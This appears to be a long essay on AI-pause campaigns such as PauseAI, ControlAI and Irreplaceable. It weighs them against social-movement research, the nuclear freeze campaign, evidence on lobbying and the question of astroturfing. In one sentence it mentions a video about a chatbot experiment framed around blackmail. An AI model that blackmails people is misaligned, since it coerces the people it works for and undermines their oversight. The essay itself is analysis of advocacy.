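### William Gamson's 53 groups

The best-known evidence comes from *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by the sociologist William Gamson. He took a random sample of 53 American groups that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. For each group, he asked whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative and whether the people it spoke for gained what it sought. According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, 58% of the groups achieved at least one of these.

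According to *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998), Gamson found that groups with a single issue were more successful than groups with several. Gamson also found that the 43% of groups that split did worse than the rest. The two findings may be connected, since members of a group with one demand have less to disagree about.

But the comparison may be unfair to groups with many issues. Groups that wanted to replace the people in power usually failed, and such groups tend to want many other changes too. Gamson mostly used simple tables that compared success with one characteristic at a time, so he couldn't easily separate the effect of having many issues from that of wanting to replace those in power. Giugni (1994) describes other objections in *The outcomes of social movements*, including that one group's success may have depended on another's and that trade unions made up a large share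 of the sample.

Gamson published his data, and Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalyzed it in *The success of protest groups*, using methods that weigh several factors at once. The most important factor in success was not trying to displace the opponent, followed by having many alliances, avoiding splits, having specific and limited goals, and being willing to use sanctions. Narrow goals still helped, but less than allies did. A campaign that recruits many partners behind one limited demand would have both advantages.

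The sociologist Jack Goldstone disagreed much more strongly. In a 1980 reanalysis, he found that a group's success depended on whether the whole country was in crisis, and that the group's organization and tactics had no effect. If he was right, AI campaigners should worry less about wording and more about being ready for events like the alarming news of September 2026. In 1992, Frey and colleagues reran the analysis on a sample that included Goldstone's corrections. They again found that groups did better if they stayed united and didn't try to displace their opponents, but they thought a good explanation would also need to include outside circumstances.

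The finding about displacement may matter more to AI groups than the one about single issues. PauseAI can tell AI companies that they could keep selling their existing models. Stop AI also has one main demand, but a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence would take away OpenAI's stated purpose. OpenAI would presumably fight such a ban much harder than a temporary halt.

### The freeze that fit on a ballot

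The campaign for a nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a Pause. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Specialists had spent years arguing about how many warheads each side should have. Forsberg's demand didn't require agreement on a number, because each side would stop where it was.

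People could support the freeze for different reasons. Doctors warned that they couldn't treat the victims of a nuclear war, clergy thought it wrong to threaten whole cities, and other supporters wanted the money spent at home. The demand was also short enough to put on a ballot. In November 1980, voters in part of western Massachusetts approved it, including most towns that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. Two years later it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

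On 12 June 1982, up to a million people marched to New York's Central Park. Even this march made more than one demand, since its main slogan combined freezing the arms race with funding human needs. The organizers quarreled over whether to oppose American military intervention abroad.

By then, politicians in Washington were changing what a freeze meant. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield had introduced a resolution that left the two governments to decide when and how to achieve one. Two other senators, with Reagan's support, proposed a freeze at equal and sharply reduced levels, which would have let the United States build new weapons in the meantime. Both camps could tell voters they wanted a freeze. In August the House of Representatives chose a version close to Reagan's by 204 votes to 202.

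The campaign's supporters won the next House vote, in May 1983, by 278 to 149. But the resolution wasn't binding, and one amendment would have ended the freeze unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Three weeks later, 239 members voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile that an actual freeze would have stopped. At least 82 of the House's 435 members must have voted for both. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

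The political scientist David Meyer argues in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that the nuclear freeze campaign weakened as it entered mainstream politics. Politicians and established organizations adopted the freeze as a general expression of support for arms control, and activists accepted this because it brought money, publicity and respectability. By the 1984 election, public attention had moved to the economy. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, supported a freeze and lost 49 states. The campaign merged with the older peace group SANE in 1987, and the combined organization is now called Peace Action.

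Forsberg's demand for a nuclear freeze was very clear, but its simplicity made it easy to endorse, even for politicians who had no intention of carrying it out. If the campaign had asked members of Congress to vote against money for particular missiles, it would have won fewer votes but learned who its real supporters were. AI groups could face the same problem with a "pause in principle", which commits a company chief to nothing until everyone else agrees.

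### Did Washington and Moscow step back?

Irreplaceable used the nuclear freeze movement to promote its October 2026 walkout. It wrote on its web page that experts called the idea naive, a million people filled Central Park, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." It also wrote that "they walked out in 1982", but the Central Park rally was held on a Saturday, 12 June.

The timing doesn't fit the story well. Reagan proposed talks on long-range nuclear weapons in May 1982, a month before the march. The freeze campaign was already popular and may have influenced him, but the march could not have. US-Soviet relations then got worse. In March 1983 Reagan announced a missile defense plan, and in September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In November new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on them.

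Reagan took a friendlier tone in January 1984. In December 1987, more than five years after the march, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev's own policies contributed a great deal to that agreement.

A more modest claim is easier to defend. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, drawing on a 1993 study by Joseph, concludes that the freeze campaign failed to halt the arms race but put arms control on Reagan's agenda and softened his view of the Soviet Union. The chapter considers political calculation the most likely reason, since arms control had wide public support, and this is plausible because Reagan was about to seek re-election. But this account credits a campaign that had spent years winning local votes rather than the one-day rally in Central Park. It is also a discouraging precedent for anyone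 who thinks the world has only a few years to stop superintelligence.

### What the AI groups ask for

PauseAI's leaders, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, argue that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs "one clear, defensible demand". They see the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe and would support a better way if one appeared. Fournes has described PauseAI's real product as a large body of voters who understand catastrophic risk and could also support other measures, such as an international AI agency. This flexibility is sensible, but members who joined to win a pause may not welcome a change of plan.

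Irreplaceable's slogan, "Freeze AI Now", covers a much wider range of grievances. Its partners include National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and Schools Drop ICE. On its page, Irreplaceable accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and surveilling communities, and it quotes people inside those companies who fear extinction. Forsberg named the activities that would stop, but "Freeze AI Now" could refer to training new models, selling existing ones or building data centers. A senator who blocked a few data centers could claim to have frozen AI while companies went on training stronger models elsewhere.

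Stop AI has been moving toward a broader message too. In 2025 its leader Matthew Hall began raising other concerns alongside extinction, and Wynd Kaufmyn's message from jail mentioned issues ranging from jobs to Gaza. The table compares the groups' demands by how easily an outsider could tell whether they had been met.

| Campaign | Demand | Main reasons given | How to tell whether it has succeeded |
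|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Treaty against training more powerful general AI | Extinction and other catastrophes | Governments sign it and inspectors can monitor training |
| London march, February 2026 | Company chiefs support a pause in principle | Many | The chiefs say so publicly |
| ControlAI | Make it a crime to create superintelligence | Extinction | Legislators pass the law |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban on AGI | Extinction, and increasingly other harms | Legislators pass the law, though people disagree about what counts as AGI |
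| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies | Many | An assembly meets and the government obeys it |
| Irreplaceable | "Freeze AI Now" | Jobs, climate, privacy and extinction | Depends on what "freeze" covers |

A campaign can offer many reasons for a single demand. Suppose there are five worries about AI, each of which would bring 10% of people to a march, and five demands, each acceptable to 80% of people, all independent of one another. A march with one worry and one demand could attract 8% of people. Five worries behind one demand could attract 33%, because 41% of people have at least one of the worries. But if the march made all five demands, its potential support would fall to 13%, because only a third of people could accept every one.

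In practice, people who share one worry often share the others, and people who accept one demand often accept the others, so both the gain and the loss would be smaller. But the example shows why the freeze could grow so large, since people could join for many different reasons and had to accept only one proposal.

The Women's March of 2017 drew enormous crowds with a much longer list of issues. In Columbia Business School's *Successful protests require diversity and focus*, the researcher Wang argues that some of these issues, such as climate change, had little to do with gender equality, and that the resulting divisions contributed to a lack of political action. Wang contrasts the march with the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, which were just as diverse but had a single message. The contrast now looks weaker, because Congress didn't pass a police reform law after those protests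 either, and activists soon disagreed in public over whether to "defund the police".

The organisers of London's February march tried to combine many reasons with one demand, and they partly succeeded. A volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK, which has quite different priorities from PauseAI, wrote afterwards that the marchers were asking for a pause. Yet the online sign-up form had advertised the march by describing how AI was changing the way people in Britain work, write, think and talk.

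*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* is an account by a marcher who came because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone, though he is otherwise fairly optimistic about AI. He heard speakers attack monopolies and complain about nuclear-powered data centers. He was happy to chant "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but not "Stop the slop!", and chants about sending chief executives and "techbros" back to the basement disgusted him. He thought the march had mostly become a generic protest against big tech companies, and he said he probably wouldn't attend another one that PauseAI organized with a group he disliked.

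A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that more people had come and that diluting the message had done little harm. Both reactions are reasonable. Someone counting the crowd sees a bigger protest, while a marcher who disagrees with the speeches may feel the organizers used his presence to support other causes.

### Extinction or jobs?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 study of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms.

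This should reassure coalitions, because PauseAI can apparently talk about extinction without making its partners' causes seem unimportant. But people in every group were more worried about immediate harms, which helps explain why campaigners are tempted to lead with them. The study also measured only what people worried about after reading headlines, and a message can frighten people without making them want a treaty or join a march.

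The most effective warning may be about autonomous weapons, rather than extinction or jobs. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab found them to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organizing director, spoke about these weapons at the February march. However, someone who fears autonomous weapons might be content with a ban on them, which would not stop companies from building superintelligence for civilian use.

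The best evidence on what happens when campaigners bundle policies comes from climate research. In a 2020 survey experiment, Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked Americans to compare packages of policies. Climate plans were more popular when they also included affordable housing, a higher minimum wage or a job guarantee.

This seems to contradict the Belgian finding that an extra cause made marchers less persuasive, but the American respondents were choosing between packages that offered them additional benefits, while the Belgian politicians were watching a crowd that disagreed about why it had come. Bundling may therefore suit a bill better than a march. However, legislators can pass the popular parts of a package and drop the rest, a drawback the survey couldn't measure. If a bill combined help for laid-off workers with a halt to AI training, they might pass only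 the help for workers.

### Is it honest to lead with jobs?

When PauseAI appealed for funds in 2026, a potential donor who had attended the London march replied that the group's representative had given a speech there without mentioning extinction. He had noticed the same omission in PauseAI's campaigns to contact British MPs, and he worried that the group was avoiding the subject for tactical reasons. He acknowledged, however, that its core documents do describe a threat to human existence.

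Other accounts suggest he was right about one speech but not about PauseAI's speakers in general. Transformer reports that the group's leaders spoke of existential risk at the march. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* mentions "a few references to human extinction" and praises Fournes's speech, but its author felt sillier material overshadowed them.

The same critic disputed PauseAI's claim that people at the closing assembly had come round to supporting a pause. By his account, people sat at tables of about eight and discussed their worries, someone from each table read out a summary, and one person then combined the summaries into a longer list.

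*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* gives a similar description. At its author's table, three people were mostly worried about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported that everyone there wanted to be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. The final summary put extinction first in a long list. So two witnesses did not see the assembly converge on a pause. The critic suggested that somebody had innocently confused the assembly with the organizers' earlier agreement on the march's demand.

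The volunteer who defended the coalition called human disempowerment an "on-ramp" to concern about extinction. On this view, someone worried about losing her job to AI can come to see that humanity as a whole might lose control.

Leahy and Gabe set a strict standard for this kind of messaging in a 2023 essay, arguing that people are lying if they hide their beliefs in a way that will predictably mislead others, whatever their intentions. They were criticizing AI safety advocates who privately wanted AI development to stop but publicly endorsed the companies' own "responsible scaling policies", which promise safety measures as models become more capable. They said this silence made everyone who openly asked for a halt look like a fringe, and that AI companies used the apparent lack of support against them.

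One reader replied that such behavior might be misleading but isn't what most people call lying. He added that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she doesn't pretend that $15 is all she wants. Another reader doubted that all the silent people secretly agreed with Leahy and Gabe, and worried that their standard would turn real disagreement into an accusation of dishonesty.

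A third reader defended the essay with an example from the US Senate. In May 2023 a senator asked Sam Altman of OpenAI about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then brought up jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

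If Altman misled people by talking about jobs when he was asked about extinction, a campaigner who did the same would mislead them too. But a PauseAI speaker who discusses weapons for five minutes hasn't necessarily hidden anything. Nobody asked her for her worst fear, other speakers mentioned extinction, and anyone can read the group's reasons on its website. An MP who receives a letter only about jobs, however, may reasonably assume that retraining schemes would satisfy the sender, and feel tricked when he learns that the group behind the letter wants a treaty to prevent human extinction.

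Campaigners can avoid this by briefly mentioning their main concern, even when they spend most of their time on another. A speaker could tell illustrators that PauseAI shares their anger about copyright, that its main fear is extinction, and that its proposed treaty would leave today's image generators legal. Some would walk away, but the rest would be less likely to feel betrayed later.

### Can a mass movement stay precise?

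Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a mass movement would struggle to ask for useful policies even if everyone in it were honest. Leicht thinks nobody yet knows which AI safety policies will work in the long run, because the technology keeps changing. Experts can change their recommendations as they learn more, but a movement can't do this as easily, because members who have marched for one policy may see a change as betrayal and start fighting each other.

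Leicht cites a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a limit of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training as demands that would already be unworkable. PauseAI's treaty proposal contained both. The group's British branch has since stopped insisting on the GPT-4 limit without any visible backlash, which suggests that supporters, most of whom probably never knew the numbers, care less about them than Leicht expects.

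Forsberg avoided this problem by asking both sides to stop where they were. The demand "Don't train anything stronger than what exists now" works the same way and doesn't become outdated when companies release a new model. Experts still have to work out how to measure strength, which is hard, but marchers don't have to memorize a formula that may soon be wrong.

Leicht also argues that AI safety campaigners have no good way to tell whether they are making progress. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits and still judge their success by the number of deaths, but the chance of extinction cannot be observed. Some apparent victories could also make matters worse. For example, if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally, the public would know less about the danger.

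Supporters could see whether governments had signed a treaty to pause AI. They could also check, to some extent, whether companies were obeying it, because training the strongest models requires huge data centers, which are visible. They still couldn't tell how much safer the world had become, so Leicht's objection applies more to judging whether a pause was the right demand than to judging whether it had been won.

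He worries most that easier causes will take over the movement. He argues that fear of extinction won't draw large crowds by itself, so organizers will have to appeal to anger about jobs, inequality and the environment. When safety policy becomes too complicated to explain, that anger will determine what the movement asks for. Politicians could then satisfy it with rules that do little for safety. Irreplaceable's slogan shows how this might happen.

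PauseAI's leaders answer that policy experts should write the laws while ordinary supporters show that voters want them. Letters from constituents can show this without good technical arguments. The leaders also expect public anger about AI to grow with or without PauseAI. But experts can direct public pressure only if voters can tell a strong law from a weak one. In 1983, House members could vote for both a nuclear freeze and a new missile partly because many voters didn't notice the contradiction.

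Leicht would prefer many narrow organizations, each representing a group of people on an issue they care about. He points to Encode as a model, a youth organization that has made progress on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Gamson's results offer some support for this approach, since each organization would have a single issue. But separate victories for young people, artists and office workers wouldn't necessarily add up to a halt in training, so someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would still need a group that asked for one.

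Leicht compares this with the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy. He points out that its supporters couldn't easily be redirected to another cause afterward, and he thinks AI safety lacks a goal of that size. A pause seems large enough. But the majority who voted to leave in 2016 hadn't agreed on what leaving meant, and politicians spent more than three years fighting over it. Before a vote on a pause, AI campaigners will need to settle what has to stop, who will check, and what would allow training to start again.

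## Volunteers and paid staff

Settling those questions will take months of drafting and meetings, more than most people can manage after work. A campaign with enough money can pay staff to do this work. But members may then leave everything to the staff, and politicians may notice that the movement consists mostly of its employees.

### Do organizations strengthen movements or tame them?

In *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973), the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald described campaign groups that needed few members. Full-time leaders ran these groups, foundations and sympathetic outsiders funded them, and they spoke for people most of whom hadn't joined. McCarthy and Zald argued that there is nearly always enough discontent to support a movement, so whether one appears depends largely on money and skilled organizers.

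This fits AI in one respect, because far more people worry about AI than march about it. But money can't explain the rush to join PauseAI UK in September 2026, which followed alarming news rather than a large grant.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward thought that building organizations could waste a movement's best chance. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they studied American campaigns by unemployed people, industrial workers, Black Southerners and welfare claimants. They argued that poor people won concessions by striking, rioting or refusing to leave government offices, because officials wanted the disruption to stop. Organizers then drew people off the streets by signing them up as members and holding meetings. Officials encouraged this and lost interest in the new organizations once the unrest faded.

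Piven and Cloward had taken a side in this argument as advisers to the National Welfare Rights Organization, founded in 1966. They wanted it to help as many people as possible claim benefits, whether or not those people joined. Its leaders put more effort into recruiting members, and it went bankrupt in 1975. The bankruptcy fits the theory, but the organization might have collapsed sooner if it had recruited nobody.

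William Gamson's study of 53 American groups gives each side some support. Groups with a constitution, a membership list and several levels of organization succeeded more often than looser ones. Groups willing to use strikes, boycotts or violence also succeeded more often than those that were not.

Most AI campaigners have little disruptive power to lose. Unlike tenants, who can withhold rent, people marching past OpenAI's office supply nothing that the company needs. AI company employees could cause much more disruption by stopping work.

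Piven and Cloward's point about timing is more relevant. They thought upheavals were brief and that organizers should make the most of them. Fournes gave similar advice in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the chance would last days, and urged everyone in AI safety to stop other work and contact politicians and journalists. But he also said that existing organizations needed more volunteers to handle the work. That supports da Rui and Fournes's argument, made a few months earlier, that a movement must build its capacity before such a moment arrives.

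In "The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement" (1988), the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg studied 13 American groups that campaigned for legal abortion to see what changes when a movement hires professionals. Volunteers tended to start the groups and invent new tactics. Professional managers later wrote down procedures and divided the work, which helped groups survive when public interest was low. Paid staff also had more time for coalition meetings. But the groups they ran relied more on lobbying and other routine methods, and were less likely to try disruptive protest.

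The political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes mobilizing from organizing. Volunteers and paid staff can do both. A group mobilizes by getting as many people as possible to do something easy, such as sign a petition. It organizes by teaching people to lead, so that they can plan a campaign and recruit others. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Han compared more and less active local chapters of two American associations, one of doctors and one of environmentalists, and found that the most active chapters both mobilized and organized. Organizing takes longer, and its results are harder to show a donor at the end of the quarter.

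### What persuades a legislator's office

Campaigners usually write to politicians who seem likely to agree, so a favorable vote afterward is weak evidence that the messages worked. The political scientist Daniel Bergan avoided this problem in "Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?" (2009). He worked with campaigners who supported an anti-smoking bill in New Hampshire, and randomly chose which state legislators would receive their emails. Legislators who received the emails were substantially more likely to vote as the campaigners wanted.

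In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. These contacts raised the chance that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points.

These results are encouraging for volunteers, but a member of New Hampshire's lower house represents only about 3,300 people, so a few emails come from a noticeable share of constituents. A British MP represents around 100,000 people and a member of the US House more than 700,000, so they would learn much less from the same number of emails. Also, neither bill threatened a powerful industry the way a treaty to pause AI would.

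A politician may also respond to good evidence of what voters think even when no voter contacts her. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending plan. They gave randomly chosen state legislators the results for their districts, and those legislators became more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. A campaign that can afford a poll in each constituency might therefore achieve some of what a letter-writing campaign does.

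The evidence for professional persuasion is weaker. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report in "The Limits of Lobbying" that four field experiments in two state legislatures found no effect from lobbying. An expert briefing on superintelligence may work better, because many legislators know almost nothing about the subject and haven't taken a side.

Personal messages seem to influence members of Congress more than form letters do. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), by the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices, reported that 94% of staff surveyed thought a visit from constituents would have at least some influence on an undecided member. For individual emails the figure was 92%, and for form emails it was 56%. Staff may have been reluctant to admit that they ignore voters, so the gap between the answers is more informative than any one of them. Wiblin (2026),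 in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, also says that representatives take contact seriously when it is personal and takes effort. He is an advocate trying to get people to write, but the survey supports him.

### PauseAI's volunteers

PauseAI spent under $600,000 between its founding in May 2023 and mid-2026, by which time its work had spread to more than 15 countries. For most of that period, volunteers did nearly all the work. PauseAI divided them into teams, each with its own leader, chat channel and shared folder. Early funding paid for two contractors, who helped run the group's first training conference in 2025.

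When a possible local leader appears in Germany, a full-time volunteer from the national chapter helps plan a first event, travels to the city and hands out flyers with the people there. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others, and the chapter tries to make sure the group could survive its leader's departure. Elsewhere, some groups ended because one or two people moved away or got busy.

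Da Rui and Fournes call this "recursive organising", because each organizer trains others who can train more. Suppose ten organizers each train one more every six months, and the new ones do the same. After two years there would be 160 organizers if nobody left, but only ten if half left every six months. PauseAI reports that about 200 people apply to volunteer each month, but its growth depends at least as much on how many are still volunteering a year later.

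Some volunteers interrupt their careers or studies for the movement. One software developer attended the group's conference in Brussels in February 2026, then quit his job to volunteer full time. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold and helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. She believes AI could cause human extinction within two years, and says she cries about it a few times a week. Offering a salary would not produce that commitment, but a campaign that depends on people in her position could lose them suddenly if they become exhausted or run out of money.

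Volunteers in Australia say lobbying can start slowly. One spent about six hours writing his first email to a politician. When he got a meeting, a staff member told him that AI policy wasn't the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. He knew from polls that many Australians were worried about AI, and he left the meeting confused and demoralized.

The chapter now shares sample emails and compares the replies. An experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting or attend in their place. One volunteer in Tasmania got a meeting by sending a single letter. The chapter's founding director, a maths teacher with no political connections, believes he is gradually changing some politicians' minds, though "way too gradually". These are the recollections of people who kept going, and those who gave up after a few unanswered emails are unlikely to have written about it.

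PauseAI has also made contacting politicians much easier. Its email tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalized message in under a minute, and each chapter chooses which politicians to target. The French chapter used it to send an estimated 1,000 or more emails in a campaign about jobs. In Han's terms, Activoice mobilizes people, while accompanying a nervous newcomer to a meeting trains an organizer. The tool also gave PauseAI its first figures on campaign participation, which could tempt it to favor emails over training because emails are easier to count. If the messages read like form letters, a thousand of them could have less influence than a few dozen visits.

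### The executive team and the October deadline

After its change of leadership in December 2025, PauseAI hired organizing and communications directors and several country organizers. In their first six months, much as one would expect from Staggenborg's study, the new staff wrote the federation's charter, reorganized its records and built a system for responding quickly to news. They used it once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model.

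Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that chapters had planned most of the group's visible successes of early 2026 before the change. The new staff helped fund and connect this work, but it is weak evidence of what they can achieve themselves. The French chapter offers better evidence that staff and volunteers can reinforce each other. It has its own payroll and more than 100 paying members, and started ten new local groups in about six months.

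Salaries also gave PauseAI a recurring expense. In mid-2026, it warned that its money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year just to keep the executive team and hold two conferences. With about $1 million, it could hire directors of policy, operations and fundraising and two more regional organizers. With $3.5 million, it could also pay for advertising and send lobbyists to several capitals, and would start to look more like ControlAI.

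A volunteer asked what would happen to local projects if the central team disappeared. Fournes replied that a large donation should keep the group going for two more months, moving the deadline to around December. At the survival budget, two months cost about $50,000. He expected to find the rest of the money, and said that otherwise PauseAI would return to a volunteer-driven structure.

That fallback is an advantage of having begun with volunteers. Chapters could keep meeting politicians after the money for salaries ran out, though they would lose the staff who connect them. PauseAI's British chapter had its own shortfall. It cost about £100,000 a year to run and had no promise of central funding beyond June, but it still organized the rally of 21 November. Gates argues that a shortage of money harms a group well before it closes, because leaders who fear running out stop attempting ambitious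 things.

PauseAI US also combines a small staff, three employees in mid-2026, with volunteers. In one recruitment notice, it sought unpaid local group leaders who already knew something about AI governance and could give five to ten hours a week. Four leaders giving ten hours each would work as many hours as one full-time employee, and each would also know different local people.

### ControlAI's briefings and videos

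ControlAI starts with politicians and the public, and asks less of its supporters. Its paid staff explain superintelligence to legislators and ask them to support its campaign publicly. In an early round of meetings with 70 British MPs and peers, 31 agreed to take a public stand. By August 2026, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers supported the campaign.

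Fewer than one in ten members of both houses of the British Parliament are supporters, but they include a former minister for AI. The supporters' names are public, so voters can ask them to keep their word.

An endorsement commits a politician to little until somebody asks her to act on it. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Even if all of them were ControlAI supporters, they made up little more than half of the MPs and peers who support the group. Others may have agreed with the letter but never received it.

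ControlAI doesn't publish a budget alongside these figures. Fournes puts its operating budget at "an order of magnitude above ours", or roughly ten times PauseAI's, which would be around $2 million a year based on PauseAI's average spending since 2023. The true figure could be considerably higher because PauseAI's costs have risen recently. Fournes was also estimating another group's budget while explaining why PauseAI had less reach.

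ControlAI spends some of its money on online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, reports that all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel since the start of 2025 had drawn a combined total of just over 8,000 views. One video that it paid another creator to make with it got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Together, those two videos got more than 400 times as many views as the group's own channel did over that period.

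Paying for videos clearly brings an audience, but it doesn't guarantee that viewers believe the message. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". If the presenter wasn't convinced, many viewers presumably weren't either. View counts also depend on packaging. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said that his video about a chatbot experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views.

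Fournes calls ControlAI's work "shallower" than PauseAI's, but says he means this as a description, not an insult. A person can subscribe to a newsletter without mentioning AI to a friend, whereas PauseAI wants people who will also persuade their friends. Still, ControlAI helps supporters write to their representatives, and attributes part of its success in Parliament to thousands of these messages.

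Da Rui and Fournes think the two groups do different jobs. They borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a successful movement needed citizens who accept the cause as normal, organizers who build public support, reformers who work inside institutions and rebels who force the issue into the open. In their view, ControlAI supplies the reformers and PauseAI the organizers. The scheme is only a rule of thumb, and it suits the interests of a group asking donors not to choose between the two. But Bergan's results make it plausible that a briefing works better when constituents have written in.

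### Borrowing other groups' members

Irreplaceable took a third approach. Experienced climate, labor and civil rights organizers launched it, and they could start with other groups' staff, contacts and members. The sociologist Anthony Oberschall called this bloc recruitment and argued that a movement grows much faster by bringing in whole groups than by recruiting individuals one at a time. Irreplaceable held its 50-site walkout about two months after its launch.

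However, joining a union doesn't commit a nurse to a campaign about AI. National Nurses United alone has more than 200,000 members, but only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office that day. Partner groups also have other campaigns, and could return their staff to any that seemed more urgent. PauseAI's volunteers, who took three years to find, joined because of AI.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

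Each group counts what it sets out to produce.

| Group | Who does most of the work | What it produces | What it counts | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Volunteers, with a small paid team | Local organizers, protests, letters and meetings | Chapters, volunteer applications, emails, turnout | How many volunteers stay, and whether politicians respond |
| ControlAI | Paid staff and sponsored creators | Briefings, public endorsements, videos | Lawmakers briefed, supporters, views | What supporters will do when it costs them something |
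| Irreplaceable | Organizers and members of partner groups | Walkouts and petitions | Partners and protest sites | How many people will keep campaigning on AI |

Comparing groups by how many politicians support them can be misleading. In 2025 PauseAI's British chapter got about 60 politicians to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, roughly half as many as supported ControlAI's British campaign a year later. PauseAI had perhaps a tenth of the money, so it won more support for each pound. But its letter accused one company of breaking its safety commitments, which is much easier for a politician to endorse than a ban on superintelligence. Some politicians may also have signed both.

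The groups' work overlaps in Germany too. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and works closely with ControlAI, and both groups attended the same event in parliament. A politician who met both could be counted in both groups' totals, and if she changed her mind, it would be hard for either group to tell which of them had persuaded her.

PauseAI's low spending figure also excludes the value of its volunteers' time. As a hypothetical example, 50 volunteers each working ten hours a week would contribute 26,000 hours in a year. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth $520,000, nearly as much as PauseAI spent in its first three years. Fournes himself worked full time without pay for two years after a decade as an AI engineer. A donor can reasonably ignore unpaid hours when estimating how far her money will go, but a comparison of how efficient volunteers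 and staff are has to count them, because the volunteers could have spent that time on something else.

The groups could answer part of this question by using Bergan's method. They could randomly assign 400 lawmakers who haven't stated a position to four groups of 100, with one receiving a briefing, one receiving letters from constituents, one receiving both and one receiving neither at first. If 50% of those who received both later supported a ban, compared with 30% of those who received only a briefing, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The campaigners can't reach 400 lawmakers in the same week anyway, so they would lose very little by choosing the order at random, even if those who think they have only a few years might hate to leave anyone out.

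## Funding, disclosure and accusations of fake grassroots

Grassroots groups need money for staff, briefings and videos, and a politician who doesn't know where that money came from may wonder whose opinion she is hearing. In 1985 the US senator Lloyd Bentsen received many letters opposing his plan to raise taxes on alcohol. He supposedly replied that "a fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astroturf", a brand of artificial grass. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) repeats the story without confirming it, and leaves open whether the liquor industry wrote the letters, paid others to write them or drafted them for citizens to sign.

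A campaign can be astroturf even if all its supporters are sincere, as long as a sponsor directs it and hides its role. For example, someone who signs a letter drafted by a distillery may agree with every word of it.

### Firms that sell grassroots campaigns

In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studied American consulting firms that recruit citizens to write to legislators or speak at hearings on a client's behalf. About 40% of the 500 largest American companies appeared on these firms' client lists. The firms look for people who probably agree with the client and already take part in politics, then make it easy for them to act, so they seldom need to invent supporters.

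Some clients openly pay for this, and Walker didn't treat all of it as fake. But the business also produces fraud. In 2009 Bonner & Associates, a lobbying firm working for the coal industry, sent members of Congress about a dozen forged letters against a climate bill. Some used the names of real community groups in Virginia, including a local branch of the NAACP. The forgeries gave members of Congress a reason to doubt later letters from those groups.

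### What exposure does to trust

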